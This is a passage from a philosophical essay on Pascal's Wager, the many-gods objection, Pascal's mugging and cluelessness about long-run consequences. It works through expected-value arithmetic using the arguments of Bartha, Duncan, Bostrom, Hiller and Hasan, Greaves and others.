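Atheism is far ahead at first but ends up tied for last, and Peter should become a Muslim. Universalism adds 2 units to every figure in the last column, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The ranking depends on Peter's credence in each of the other everlasting religions, multiplied by the gap between that religion's reward and its punishment. For one year of eternity, this leverage calculation gives 0.03 × 30 = 0.9 for Islam, 0.03 × 20 = 0.6 for Mormonism and for Hinduism, and 0.01 × 30 = 0.3 for Christianity.

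Islam ranks above Mormonism here only because its hell is harsher. By the same reasoning, a religion in which Peter has 1% credence would overtake Islam if a year in its hell had a value of −100 units, because 0.01 × 110 = 1.1. Someone could therefore win the argument by inventing a crueler god. Jackson and Rogers see a similar danger with pleasure. If there is no limit on how much a person can experience in a moment, a "super-worldview" offering enough of it could win at a very low credence.

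They also consider a suggestion by Gregory Mougin and Elliott Sober, which they call "Atheism+", that undiscovered laws of nature might give atheists eternal pleasure after death and theists eternal pain. On their method, Atheism+ supports unbelief only for people who give it a high enough credence, and they expect most people to find some other everlasting worldview more probable. They answer the complaint that the list of possible gods is endless by saying that every decision table leaves out possibilities.

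Franklin, in *Pascal's Wager and the Origins of Decision Theory*, makes a similar point about safety engineers at nuclear power plants, who cannot indulge in inventing gods with strange motives. But an engineer can leave out a far-fetched accident because its probability is too low to matter given the damage it would do. A wagerer would have to judge a far-fetched god improbable enough to leave out in the same way, and a low probability is not enough when the prize is infinite.

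### Relative utilities

Bartha supplies the wider theory that Schlesinger's principle lacked. He replaces the value of an outcome with a ratio, measured from a fallback outcome Z that is no better than any other in play. The utility of A relative to B is the amount by which A exceeds Z, divided by the amount by which B exceeds Z. For an agent who values money at face value, if A is $50, B is $100 and Z is nothing, the ratio is 1/2. This is also the chance of winning $100 that the agent would accept in exchange for a certain $50.

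Bartha uses the link with gambles to define an infinite ratio without using an infinite number. Salvation has infinite utility relative to earthly happiness if the agent would give up earthly happiness for any nonzero chance of salvation, with Z as the result of losing. The utility of earthly happiness relative to salvation is then 0. Bartha keeps four of the five usual axioms of expected utility theory and drops only continuity, which rules out such preferences.

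The agent measures every outcome against the best one available and chooses the act with the highest expected ratio. If salvation is the best outcome, it scores 1 and every earthly outcome scores 0. The table below is Bartha's two-god table with an added column for a god who saves only unbelievers.

| | God A exists (a) | God B exists (b) | Skeptic-favoring god exists (s) | No god exists | Expected relative utility |
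|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wager for A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | a |
| Wager for B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | b |
| Believe in neither | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | s |

The agent should make the choice with the highest probability in the last column. If tails means unbelief, tossing a coin to decide whether to wager for A scores (a + s)/2, which is less than a whenever a is greater than s. So Bartha's theory restores the ranking that infinite utility had eliminated, but it doesn't favor theism. He accepts that atheism becomes the best wager for someone who thinks a god who rewards atheists is probable enough. On his account, the many-gods objection shows that the original argument tacitly assumes no other route to an infinite reward has a positive probability.

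Probability decides between the gods here because the prizes are equal. Bartha also imagines a god called Argle, who offers endless finite happiness, and another called Bargle, who offers endless infinite happiness. Suppose an agent would trade a guaranteed place in Argle's heaven for any chance of a place in Bargle's, with an ordinary earthly life if the gamble fails. That agent should bet on Bargle however improbable he is. Bartha thinks it more reasonable to refuse the trade. He proposes a postulate under which all infinitely good outcomes count as equal when the fallback is an earthly life, so that probability decides again. He describes the postulate as prudent advice rather than a requirement of rationality, and an agent who rejects it is open to ever more extravagant promises.

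*Pascal's Wager and the Dynamics of Rational Deliberation* (Bartha 2018) examines what happens to someone who keeps taking the wager. Acting on it should strengthen their belief, which changes the probabilities in the next round, and this repeats until the probabilities settle. Bartha models the process on the replicator dynamics of evolutionary game theory, in which types that do better than average increase their share of a population. In this model, the rival gods correspond to the types and compete for shares of the person's belief.

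In a simple case, two gods save only their own followers and begin with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The expected utility of wagering on each god is proportional to its probability, so under the standard replicator rule the new shares are in the ratio 0.6² to 0.4², or about 0.69 to 0.31. The next round gives about 0.84 to 0.16, and the larger share eventually approaches 1. The agent becomes nearly certain of one god without any new evidence, so it matters a great deal whether there was a good reason for starting at 0.6.

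### Duncan's modest objection

Duncan's paper, subtitled *A Defeat, Then a Resurrection*, argues that the ambitious many-gods objection fails. It then defends Duncan's own modest version, which allows that probabilities matter but holds that the wager still fails.

Let H be the very large finite reward that Duncan puts in place of infinity, c the probability of a god who saves only Christians, and s the probability of one who saves only unbelievers. Christianity then has a higher expected value than unbelief exactly when

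c − s > F/H,

where F is a finite number that depends on the earthly costs and benefits of each choice. As H grows, F/H approaches zero, and the question becomes whether c is greater than s. If c is 0.00002 and s is 0.00001, Christianity wins by a huge margin even though both gods almost certainly don't exist.

Duncan concedes that scripture favors the Christian god, since nobody has written a gospel for the skeptic-favoring one. He thinks this evidence is very weak, because people who were not eyewitnesses wrote the gospels decades after the events, and their accounts are inconsistent in places. Even weak evidence would settle the matter if nothing favored the other god, so he looks to morality for an advantage that offsets it.

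Duncan first argues that a perfect god would not deny anyone salvation because of an innocent belief. Philip Quinn had answered this kind of criticism by saying that no finite being deserves an infinite reward, so salvation is a gift and nobody can complain of not receiving it. Duncan compares this to a teacher who gives Halloween candy to every child except one with red hair. No child has earned the candy, but the teacher has still treated the red-haired child unfairly. The moral argument counts against both gods, and Duncan gives each a probability of a small fraction of 1%.

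Duncan then argues that it counts less against the skeptic-favoring god. The wager is for people who lack sufficient evidence that God exists. Unbelievers in that situation follow the evidence, so a god who saves them at least rewards an intellectual virtue. A god who withholds proof and then saves only those who believe without it is harder to excuse. Duncan doubts that anyone can weigh this consideration against scripture precisely enough to say which god is more probable. The wager therefore supports neither belief nor unbelief.

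A defender might reply that an imperfect god could have an unjust policy. Duncan answers that such a god would not be the one Christians worship, so scripture would no longer support it. A god who saves theists of every kind would be less arbitrary but would lose much scriptural support, because most scriptures favor their own believers.

Duncan relies too much on the claim that both probabilities are tiny. Two tickets in a lottery of ten million clearly have a better chance of winning than one, though both chances are tiny. The wager depends on whether c or s is larger, and one could be a hundred times the other while both stay below a tenth of a percent. His stronger point is that the evidence conflicts and comes in kinds that are hard to compare.

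Askell considers much the same evidence but suspects that, on balance, it counts against a god who shuns believers. She mentions two points in favor of such a god: God is hidden, and people are able to follow evidence. She also mentions two points against: there is historical testimony for gods who reward belief, and people can calculate expected utilities. She asks what evidence could make a god who shuns believers exactly as likely as one who rewards them. Duncan's conclusion requires only that a careful person cannot tell which is more likely. Whether a careful person can tell depends largely on how much weight scripture deserves, a question Duncan deliberately leaves aside.

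Increasing H cannot settle this disagreement, because both gods offer H and multiplying two probabilities by the same number does not change which is larger. Defenders of the wager need a reason independent of the stakes to rank their hypothesis above its rival, such as one from tradition, simplicity, testimony or ideas about what a just god would do. In *A Better Version of Pascal's Wager*, Rota (2016) builds in this requirement by claiming only that a commitment to Christian life is rationally required of someone whose evidence makes Christianity at least 50% likely. No incompatible religion can then be more probable, but reaching 50% takes much more evidence than Pascal asked for.

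## Whether opposite possibilities cancel when the stakes are finite

When a prize is finite, a mirror hypothesis doesn't cancel a wager merely by being possible. It has to be nearly as probable as the hypothesis behind the wager, and how nearly depends on the stakes. Suppose an act costs c, gains V with probability p, and loses V with probability q, where q is the probability of a mirror hypothesis. The net value of the act is

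(p × V) − (q × V) − c = (p − q)V − c.

The act is worth taking if p − q is greater than c/V or, dividing both sides by p, if q is lower than p by more than the fraction c/(pV) of p. Here pV is the expected gain if there were no mirror. The fraction c/(pV) is the tolerance, the largest proportional shortfall in the mirror's probability at which the act is still not worth taking.

These amounts all compare acting with not acting, so a hypothesis on which refusing to act earns a reward of V counts against acting as much as one on which acting does V of damage.

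Suppose V is a trillion, p is one in a billion, and c is 10. The expected gain without a mirror, pV, is 1,000, so the tolerance, c/(pV), is 10/1,000, or 1%.

| Mirror's probability as a share of p | Expected gain | Expected loss | Cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,000 | 500 | 10 | 490 |
| 98% | 1,000 | 980 | 10 | 10 |
| 99% | 1,000 | 990 | 10 | 0 |
| 100% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 | −10 |
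| 101% | 1,000 | 1,010 | 10 | −20 |

If the mirror is half as probable as the original hypothesis, it removes half of the expected gain, but the act is still clearly worth doing. If V is 10³⁰ instead of a trillion, the expected gain is 10²¹ and the tolerance shrinks to one part in 10²⁰, which is finer than anyone can compare two speculative probabilities.

The same sensitivity can count against the act. With V at 10³⁰, a mirror more probable than the original hypothesis by one part in a million gives the act an expected loss of about 10¹⁵. The ordinary cost of 10 determines the choice only if the two probabilities agree to within the tolerance. Otherwise, the remote possibilities determine it, either for or against the act.

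The gain and the loss can differ in size. If the mirror hypothesis involves a loss of W, the net value is pV − qW − c, and a loss ten times as large as the gain needs only a tenth of the probability to offset it. For the two to cancel, pV and qW have to match to within the same tolerance as before. If there are several hypotheses on each side, the total expected gain and total expected loss have to match.

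### Pascal's mugging

In *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky invented an extreme test of this arithmetic. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. With two arrows, 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 27, or 7,625,597,484,987. With three, the number is a tower of exponents made of that many 3s, and with four it is vastly larger again.

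Even if the threat is absurdly improbable, the mugger can increase the number of victims enormously while barely reducing its probability further. Yudkowsky shows this for an agent who uses a formal version of Occam's razor, in which a hypothesis loses half its probability for every extra bit in the shortest computer program that describes it. Magic powers from outside our universe would take a long program to describe, but the number of victims takes only a few symbols. Yudkowsky suggests writing a decimal point, as many zeros as the Bible is long, and then a 1. Multiplying that fraction by 3↑↑↑↑3 still gives, for practical purposes, 3↑↑↑↑3.

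Yudkowsky doesn't think the many-gods objection solves Pascal's mugging, although he thinks it easily defeats Pascal's original wager. In that wager the rewards are infinite, and a god who favors skeptics, whom he calls "Professor God", can offset Pascal's god. Finite rewards cancel only if the sums come out equal. Yudkowsky argues that an AI that insisted on calculating would base its decision almost entirely on whatever tiny differences remained between the tiny probabilities. He would sooner doubt his own understanding of rationality than pay the mugger five dollars, but he admits that he has no satisfactory solution.

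*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom 2009) turns the threat into an offer and uses smaller numbers. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet, which holds 10 livres, worth one happy day to Pascal. The mugger claims to be an Operator of the Seventh Dimension who can deliver any finite reward. Pascal assigns a probability of 1 in 10 quadrillion to the man having such powers and keeping whatever promise he makes. The mugger then promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days. Pascal can expect to gain 100 happy days by giving up one, so he hands over the wallet.

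The tolerance here is again 1%. If someone else might give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion days for refusing, and the probability of this is at least 99% of the probability that the mugger delivers, Pascal has no reason to pay. But the mugger can raise his offer. If his reward and the imagined reward for refusing both grow a million times larger, with the probabilities unchanged, the tolerance falls to one part in 100 million. If only the mugger's reward grows, paying has the higher expected value.

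### Four ways to get stuck

*How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan, 2023) continues Bostrom's dialogue. Pascal first tries to escape by adjusting his probabilities, and Hiller and Hasan eventually rescue him with a "many muggers" version of the many-gods objection.

Bostrom's Pascal went wrong by stating a minimum probability that the mugger would keep any promise at all, which let the mugger name a reward large enough to exploit it. Hiller and Hasan's Pascal insists on hearing the reward first. He says the chance of actually receiving x promised days of bliss is

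1 / (10⁶ × (x + 1,000)).

Multiplying this by x gives less than a millionth of a day however large x is, so no single promise is worth a wallet. Pascal doesn't know which promise the mugger will make, and he guesses that a promise of x days has a 1/2ˣ chance. The expected value of the whole deal is still negligible.

The mugger then introduces his Boss. If the mugger was going to promise x days, the Boss will arrange for 2ˣ others to silently promise the same. Their number exactly offsets Pascal's factor of 1/2ˣ, so each possible x now adds x / (10⁶ × (x + 1,000)) to the expected value. This amount approaches one millionth as x grows, so the sum over all possible x is infinite. Pascal gives the story about the Boss only one chance in 1,000 quadrillion, but an infinite sum divided by 1,000 quadrillion is still infinite.

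Pascal recognizes the St. Petersburg game, in which the prize doubles with every head before the first tail. Each extra head halves the chance and doubles the prize, so every run length adds the same amount to the expected value, which is therefore infinite. He recently paid a million rubles to play and won four rubles. The mugger replies that his version is harder to avoid because it requires no coin or bank. Anyone could make such an offer anywhere, and a person could even imagine that the next stranger they meet is silently making it.

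Pascal could use a probability that falls faster, with 2ˣ in the denominator instead of x. This makes the sum finite again, but his only reason for choosing the new function is that the old one implied he should pay, and he would have to change it again for the next Boss. He could also refuse to state any probabilities, but he has no independent reason to refuse here, and he would have to ask what else he may decline to assess. All four options therefore leave him either paying or making an exception he can't justify, and he decides to pay.

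### The many-muggers reply

A Stranger then asks how anyone knows that the mugger's friends are on the mugger's side. One of them might give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion days because he refused to pay. The mugger calls this outlandish, but he has been telling Pascal not to give zero probability to anything possible. The mugger also can't say what other offers Pascal might receive if he keeps his wallet. Pascal needs to know this to apply expected value theory, which compares the prospects of paying with those of refusing.

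Hiller and Hasan explain the mugger's trick in terms of salience. A possibility is decision-theoretically salient for someone who has "taken account of the possibility in one's decision structure", for example by including it in a series to which they assign probabilities, even if they haven't thought about it individually. The mugger made the remote rewards for paying salient and left out the remote rewards for refusing. With Bostrom's numbers, Pascal calculated the value of paying as 100 − 1 = 99. If refusing has equally good remote prospects, the calculation should have been 100 − 100 − 1 = −1.

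Pascal first tries to justify this by saying that everything that violates the laws of nature has the same minimal probability. The mugger objects that some of these scenarios combine several others, and a combination can't be more probable than any of its parts. If the parts are independent, it is much less probable. The Stranger agrees and proposes instead that each unlikely outcome of one choice has a counterpart under the other with the same probability and reward, so Pascal can ignore both.

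The Stranger's example is a wallet that grows wings. If the mugger takes the wallet home, it might fly into his sink, and if Pascal keeps it, it might fly into Pascal's. Paying makes the first event more likely and the second less likely, but as far as anyone can tell, the two are equally likely. The mugger replies that his sink is probably bigger. The Stranger concedes that some of these possibilities may be objectively more likely than their counterparts, but says Pascal has no reason to assign a greater total expected value to either set.

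This reply is better than the usual complaint that the mugger is probably lying, since Pascal already took that into account when he gave the promise one chance in 10 quadrillion. It also doesn't require him to choose a special probability function in advance. If every remote reward for paying is matched by an equal and opposite possibility, the pair doesn't affect his choice, however large the reward.

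### Discounting for symmetry

The mugger accuses Pascal of treating a small probability as zero, which some philosophers recommend. Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, argues that we should discount very small probabilities to zero regardless of the utilities involved, because people who maximize expected utility in cases like the mugging will very probably end up poor for no good reason. Hiller and Hasan reject this policy. They hold that Pascal may ignore the mugger's offer because an opposite possibility offsets it, and that he would have to take an equally small probability seriously if nothing offset it.

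The first contrast case is a car trip. Its emissions have a slight chance of making the world worse and an even slighter chance of making it better. Pascal counts the difference as a reason against frivolous drives, even though both probabilities are tiny. He still drives to work because he thinks the benefits outweigh the expected harm.

In the other case, the mugger might knock Pascal out in about ten seconds. Any reasonable person would step back. But the mugger observes that the blow could land at ten seconds plus one quadrillionth of a second, or plus two quadrillionths, and so on. Each possibility is almost infinitely improbable, perhaps more so than the offer of bliss, so someone who ignores every sufficiently small probability would ignore them all and stand still. The natural remedy is to add the probabilities together before deciding whether the total is negligible, but the mugger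 objects that each possibility should be assessed independently. The Stranger answers that stepping away makes each blow less likely and makes no matching set of blows more likely, so the possibilities all favor moving and there is nothing to discount.

Kaczmarek, in *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, also thinks that size alone cannot explain which long shots we may ignore. In his example, a warlord offers to release medicine that would save millions of children, in exchange for pocket change, if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn in seven days. Kaczmarek would pay the warlord, but not a man who promises to save a quadrillion people by magic. On his account, we may ignore outlandish outcomes, which could happen only if some picture of the world we barely believe were true. Snow in Los Angeles is rare but fits what we know about weather.

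Symmetry seems to give the same verdicts here, since paying the warlord clearly makes the rescue more likely and nobody has a comparable story in which keeping the change frees the medicine. Kaczmarek's rule has the advantage of not requiring anyone to show that two tiny probabilities match. But he notices an awkward consequence when two outlandish bets are equally unlikely and one pays twice as much as the other. If agents may choose which outlandish outcomes to ignore, they may ignore the larger prize, count the smaller one, and take the worse bet. Requiring them to ignore both would avoid this, though he leans toward leaving people free to gamble on outlandish outcomes.

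Sanjay's Effective Altruism Forum post *Does this solve Pascal's Muggings?* offers a simpler symmetry test. If an argument for doing something works equally well for doing the opposite, Sanjay treats it as a mugging and ignores it. In one of his examples, a woman whose predictions have always come true says that her country will probably explode. The inhabitants can save it by all stamping the correct foot at once, but nobody knows which foot that is, and stamping the wrong one destroys the country instantly. Sanjay concludes that the argument for a left-foot campaign fails because the campaign is as likely to destroy the country as to save it.

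A commenter pointed out that this is a mistake. If the country has an 80% chance of exploding anyway, everyone stamping the left foot raises its chance of survival from 20% to 50%. The two stories about the left foot are equally probable, but their stakes differ when measured against doing nothing. Stamping raises the chance of survival by 80 percentage points if the left foot is correct and lowers it by only 20 if it is wrong. The expected gain is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and the expected loss is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, so the campaign has a net value of 0.3. A mirror story that sounds symmetrical can therefore have much less leverage than the original.

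### The mugger's word

The mugger has promised a reward for paying, and nobody has promised one for refusing, which could make a reward for paying more probable than a reward for refusing. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post argued that the two possibilities should cancel. He wrote that typing "QWERTYUIOP" might cause vast suffering outside our simulated universe, but he types it anyway because nothing makes that outcome more likely than its opposite. Another commenter replied that the mugger's threat is different because the mugger said he would carry it out, and people keep their word more often than chance would predict.

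Others doubted that this generalization covers the mugger, who claims not to be an ordinary person. If his claim is true, what we know about people's honesty may not apply to him, and if it is false, he has told an outrageous lie for profit. One reply was that even a very strange being's words are probably at least slightly correlated with its actions, and a very small correlation is enough when 3↑↑↑↑3 lives depend on it.

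The philosopher Derek Shiller made the point more carefully in reply to Sanjay's post. Some philosophers regard testimony as a basic source of evidence, so that a person's saying something is always at least a slight reason to believe it. Even if they are almost certainly wrong, nobody should be completely certain of that, so actual testimony deserves a small edge over testimony we make up. Suppose Pascal thinks there is one chance in a million that the mugger's word makes his story twice as probable as its mirror, and that otherwise the two are equally probable. The mugger's story is then more probable by one part in a million, which is far inside the 1% tolerance of Bostrom's example, so Pascal should still refuse. But if the mugger multiplies his offer by more than 10,000 and the probabilities don't change, Pascal should pay.

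Sanjay answered that he could make the reward for refusing as large as he needed to outweigh any such edge. The formula for unequal stakes allows this, but a commenter objected that it would defeat every decision based on expected value. Someone about to give to an animal charity, for instance, could imagine a demon who will torture everyone on Earth if they donate, and then increase the imagined torture until donating looks like a mistake. The objection is right, because Sanjay would be choosing W to get the answer he wants, just as the mugger does.

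Opportunity cost is a better reason for the stakes on the other side to grow. Another participant in the discussion argued that if anyone can really produce rewards on this scale, Pascal's money and time become more valuable, because he could use them to look for a more credible source of such rewards. The opportunity cost of paying would then rise with the mugger's offer. This gives some reason to expect pV and qW to increase together, but not to remain equal to within one part in a million.

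Hiller and Hasan argue that the mugger's words are evidence against his having the powers he claims. By Bayes' theorem, the strength of this evidence depends on how likely he would be to make the speech if he had the powers, compared with how likely he would be to make it if he didn't. Suppose Pascal starts with one chance in a quadrillion that a stranger has such powers. Suppose also that one powerless stranger in a thousand would try this trick, but only one all-powerful being in a million would bother, since a being who can create quadrillions of happy days has little need for 10 livres. After hearing the speech, Pascal should think the powers a thousand times less probable than before. Bostrom's mugger explains that Pascal's currency is worth a lot in the Seventh Dimension, but a swindler would also have an explanation ready.

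The blog post *Reply To (Eliezer Yudkowsky): Pascal's Muggle Infinitesimal Priors and Strong Evidence* makes a similar point about incentives. At first the mugger gains by lying, and if people pay him, others can exploit them in the same way. The post argues that the case changes when he returns with impressive evidence of his powers, because he then no longer benefits from lying.

The Bayesian argument convincingly shows that testimony doesn't automatically make a claim more probable, and it greatly reduces the expected value of the mugger's offer. But it concerns the probability that he has the powers, while Pascal's choice depends on how much more likely a reward is for paying than for refusing. If the mugger has the powers and wants the wallet, he seems more likely to reward Pascal for handing it over than for keeping it. His speech makes this scenario less probable, but it doesn't make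 him more likely to reward refusal than payment.

Hiller and Hasan reply that some other being is at least as likely to reward Pascal for refusing. But if Pascal counts unseen benefactors who reward people for keeping their wallets, he also has to count those who reward people for giving them away. If the two groups balance exactly, the mugger's offer still slightly favors paying, and a large enough offer makes paying the better choice. To avoid this result, Pascal needs the benefactors who favor refusal to be slightly more probable, or the probability of the mugger's promise to fall fast enough as the promise grows. The second option brings back the problem of choosing a probability function, which the many-muggers reply was supposed to let him avoid.

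### Having no reason to think them unequal

The Stranger's case ultimately depends on Pascal having no reason to favor one set of remote outcomes over the other. Balfour (2021) tests this kind of claim in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, using a case that involves no magic. A mugger in a pub tells a descendant of Pascal that buying him a pint will fund a vaccine against a plague that would otherwise end humanity. The descendant gives the story one chance in a quadrillion of being true, but still buys the pint. With ten quadrillion future lives at stake, the pint saves ten lives in expectation, or a tenth of a life if humanity is 99% likely to go extinct later anyway.

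The mugger then warns the descendant that every action carries some risk of ending humanity. If he drives to one shop, he might collide with a diplomat who is about to prevent a nuclear war. The descendant responds that the other shop's fierce orange packaging could make some future leader irritable enough to start a crisis, whereas the first shop uses a calming blue. Since he can tell such stories about both shops, he proposes to treat the risks as equal and shop wherever he likes.

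Balfour's mugger denies that this follows. Two catastrophes can both be possible without being equally likely, and the smallest difference in their probabilities is enough to decide the choice. The arithmetic supports him. After the reduction for later extinction, the expected loss from a catastrophe is about 10¹⁴ lives. If the more convenient shop saves half an hour, it saves roughly a millionth of a life, since Balfour counts about twenty thousand days in a lifetime. Convenience should therefore settle the choice only if the two trips' chances of causing extinction differ by less than one in 10²⁰, and the stories about diplomats and orange packaging don't show that the chances are that close.

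Hiller and Hasan say that their reply works against Balfour only to the extent that the risks are symmetrical, though they think some of them are. That condition is easy to satisfy in a game with a known mechanism. A coin's physical symmetry, for example, is a positive reason to give heads and tails nearly equal chances. Pascal knows of no such mechanism for comparing a Seventh Dimension that rewards payment with one that rewards refusal, and he only fails to find a difference between them. One might be twice as probable as the other for reasons he hasn't thought of, which would put them far outside the 1% tolerance.

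Pairing is also harder when there are infinitely many possibilities. LessWrong's reference page *Pascal's Mugging* reports a proof by Peter de Blanc that if an agent gives some probability to every hypothesis a computer could represent, and if utilities can be arbitrarily large, the expected utility of any outcome may not exist, because the sum is undefined. Hiller and Hasan pair the terms of two infinite series and cancel them. Classical decision theory instead calculates the expected value of each act separately and then compares the totals, which it can't do if neither total exists. Cancelling the pairs first may be sensible, but it requires a rule that the classical theory doesn't include.

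When Pascal can't tell which story is likelier, he can suspend judgment about whether one is more likely, less likely or exactly as likely as the other, rather than assign them equal probabilities. *Should you go with your best guess?* (DiGiovanni, 2025) describes this option. If Pascal takes it, he has no definite value of p − q to multiply by V, so he can't use the formula to decide whether to pay.

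## Evidential symmetry and cluelessness

Suspending judgment about a coin toss would be odd, because the probability of heads is one half. To decide whether a wager and its mirror cancel, we need to know when having no reason to favor either hypothesis justifies giving both the same probability. Philosophers have mostly discussed this question in the context of ordinary good deeds, any of which might have terrible, unforeseeable consequences.

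### Unforeseeable consequences

James Lenman argues in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000) that if we judge acts by all their consequences, we almost never know whether an act is good, because most of its consequences lie in a future we can't predict. Mogensen illustrates the worry in *Maximal cluelessness* (2019) with a story about Johann Kühberger, who directed the music at the cathedral in Passau. Kühberger said that as a boy he had saved another boy, Adolf Hitler, from drowning in the Danube.

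Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), explains how even helping an old woman across the road could have effects on this scale. The help shifts the timing of her trip home and her helper's by a few seconds. They in turn delay or hurry other people, some of whom will conceive a child that day. A few seconds' difference almost certainly means that a different sperm fertilizes the egg, so the couple has a different child. That child's life alters other people's schedules, and the differences multiply down the generations.

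Greaves uses the mathematics of random walks to argue that the many accidental effects of helping the old woman will almost certainly not cancel out, and that their sum will probably be much larger than the benefit to her. Suppose each effect makes the world one unit better or worse, with equal chances and independently of the others. The expected total is zero, but its average distance from zero grows with the square root of the number of effects, from about 8 units after 100 effects to about 80 after 10,000.

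But a decision depends on expected value, and Greaves argues that these effects do cancel in expectation. Helping the woman might lead to an extra murderous dictator in the 22nd century when refusing would not. It is also possible that refusing would lead to the dictator and helping would not, and nothing we know favors either possibility. If each has probability r and the dictator would do D units of harm, together they contribute −rD + rD = 0 to the difference in expected value between helping and refusing. The same holds for every other unforeseeable effect, which leaves only the foreseeable benefit to the woman.

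For this purpose, Greaves counts an effect as foreseeable if we have clear overall reason to think it more likely after one act than after the other, even if it is very unlikely after both. A one-in-a-billion risk of disaster therefore stays in the calculation if one of the acts clearly raises it.

### The principle of indifference

Lenman had rejected this kind of reasoning because it relies on the principle of indifference, which he considered false. According to this principle, a rational person who assumes that one of several mutually exclusive hypotheses is true must give them equal probabilities if they are evidentially symmetric, meaning that the person's evidence supports them equally.

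The standard objection to assigning equal probabilities in this way is that it leads to contradictions, because we can divide up the possibilities in more than one way. In Greaves's example, you know only that someone is about to take a book from a shelf and that each book's cover has a single color. If you divide the possibilities into "red" and "not red", red gets a probability of 1/2, but if you list six possible colors, it gets 1/6. Even the number of colors is arbitrary, since turquoise could count as a kind of blue or as a color of its own.

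We could say that neither way of dividing the colors is natural, so the principle doesn't apply to the book. That reply is harder to make about continuous quantities, because there can be several natural ways to measure them. Suppose a driver covered 60 kilometers in somewhere between one and three hours. If all durations in that range are equally likely, there is a 1/2 chance that the trip took less than two hours, which would mean an average speed above 30 kilometers an hour. But the average speed was between 20 and 60 kilometers an hour, and if all speeds in that range are equally likely, there is a 3/4 chance that it was above 30.

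The problem affects wagers too. A critic who names one way for an act to help and three ways for it to backfire might treat all four as equally likely and conclude that the act has a 75% chance of backfiring. Someone who groups them into "helps" and "backfires" gets 50%, and a defender can lower the figure further by naming more ways to help. The number of hypotheses people have named for an outcome is a poor guide to its probability.

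Many philosophers have concluded that we should abandon the principle of indifference. Greaves replies that the contradictions refute only its unrestricted form. If all you know is that someone is about to toss a coin, you should give heads a probability of 1/2 even though you don't know whether the coin is fair. She adds that the statistics behind medical trials usually start by treating the possibilities alike, so anyone who rejected all such reasoning would have no grounds for following a doctor's advice. Elinor Mason had defended a similar position in *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004), arguing that we cannot justify the principle independently but that practical rationality is impossible without it.

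Greaves needs only a restricted principle for exact counterparts. If swapping the two acts turns one story into the other, and nothing we know bears on which way round the acts go, we should give the stories equal probabilities. She admits that nobody yet knows how to state the right restriction in general, and she relies on the intuition that the old woman's case falls within it. The book example, where no such swap turns "red" into "not red", gives no reason to doubt this case, because the old woman's stories stay paired however finely we divide them. If we separate European dictators from Asian ones, we have to do so in the stories about refusing as well as those about helping, so every story still has its counterpart.

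### Simple and complex cluelessness

Greaves calls cases like the old woman's simple cluelessness, and thinks they pose no problem for anyone who goes by expected value. She is more worried about complex cluelessness, in which three conditions hold for a choice between two acts, A and B:

1. There are some reasons to expect A's unforeseeable consequences to be systematically and substantially better than B's.
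2. There are also some reasons to expect B's to be systematically and substantially better than A's.
3. It is unclear how to weigh the two sets of reasons.

Her main example is a donation to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that distributes insecticide-treated bednets. Charity evaluators ranked it highly because it cheaply prevents the deaths of children under five. But a child who survives adds a person to the population for perhaps 60 years and may later have children, though parents who expect their children to survive may have fewer of them. A larger population may put more strain on natural resources, but Mogensen cites historical evidence that larger populations also produce more technical innovation. Greaves also mentions Emily Clough's worry that when outsiders pay for health services, governments may provide less and citizens may demand less of them. Together, these effects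 could be much larger than the benefit to the children.

The arguments that the world is overpopulated and the arguments that it is underpopulated draw on different evidence and need not be equally strong. Swapping the acts does not turn one set of arguments into the other. Greaves says that no remotely plausible principle requires us to give a claim a probability of 50% whenever the arguments about it are inconclusive.

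A simplified calculation shows how much depends on the weighing. Suppose a donation does 1 unit of direct good, and that its indirect effects are either 5 units of further good, with probability p, or 5 units of harm. The expected value of donating is

1 + 5p − 5(1 − p) = 10p − 4,

which is positive only if p is above 40%. If this were simple cluelessness, p would be 50% and the donation would be worth 1 unit, exactly its direct benefit. In a complex case, p could just as reasonably be 30%, which makes the donation worth −1, or 60%, which makes it worth 2.

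### Reversed stories and specific reasons

A critic who creates a mirror hypothesis by reversing the wager's story relies on simple cluelessness. If the evidence favors neither direction, the two hypotheses cancel out whatever the stakes, and the choice depends on ordinary benefits and drawbacks. The wallet that might grow wings and fly into either man's sink is close to a pure case of simple cluelessness.

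Greaves's principle also gives the shopper in Balfour's story a better reply to his mugger. The shopper should have paired a diplomat on the road to one shop with a diplomat on the road to the other, because the stories about the diplomat and the orange packaging are not counterparts. That pairing would fail only if he knew of a relevant difference between the roads, such as an embassy on one of them.

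Duncan's modest version of the many-gods objection relies on specific reasons, setting scripture against considerations of justice. Reasons this different do not cancel each other out. A critic who offers them removes the defender's grounds for saying that the wager is worth more than nothing, without showing that it is worth nothing.

Raising the stakes doesn't help the defender here, just as it didn't with Duncan's two gods, because it makes the decision more important without making it any clearer whether the act's expected value is positive. Suppose an act costs 1 unit and could either gain or lose V, and the chance of the gain minus the chance of the loss is somewhere between −1 and +2 percentage points. If V is 1,000, the act's expected value is between −11 and 19 units. If V is 10,000, it is between −101 and 199.

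### A difference of degree

PhilArchive's *Results for 'Cluelessness'* lists a 2019 reply by Lok Lam Yim, who argues that the distinction between the two kinds of cluelessness fails and that cluelessness is a worse problem than Greaves believes. Perfectly symmetric real choices are hard to find. Helping the old woman makes her slightly less likely to be hit by a car, so it slightly lengthens her expected life. A longer life affects her family's time and savings and the public health budget, and there are reasons to expect some of these effects to be good and others bad. If the case fails Greaves's conditions, it does so only because the effects are not substantial, which is a matter of degree.

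Greaves herself points out that everyday life is full of complex cases, such as deciding whether a government should go to war, which job to take, whether to have children and whether to give up caffeine. Most people make such decisions without feeling paralyzed. She concludes that either it is a mistake to feel paralyzed about charity, or her three conditions do not capture what makes the charity case uncomfortable.

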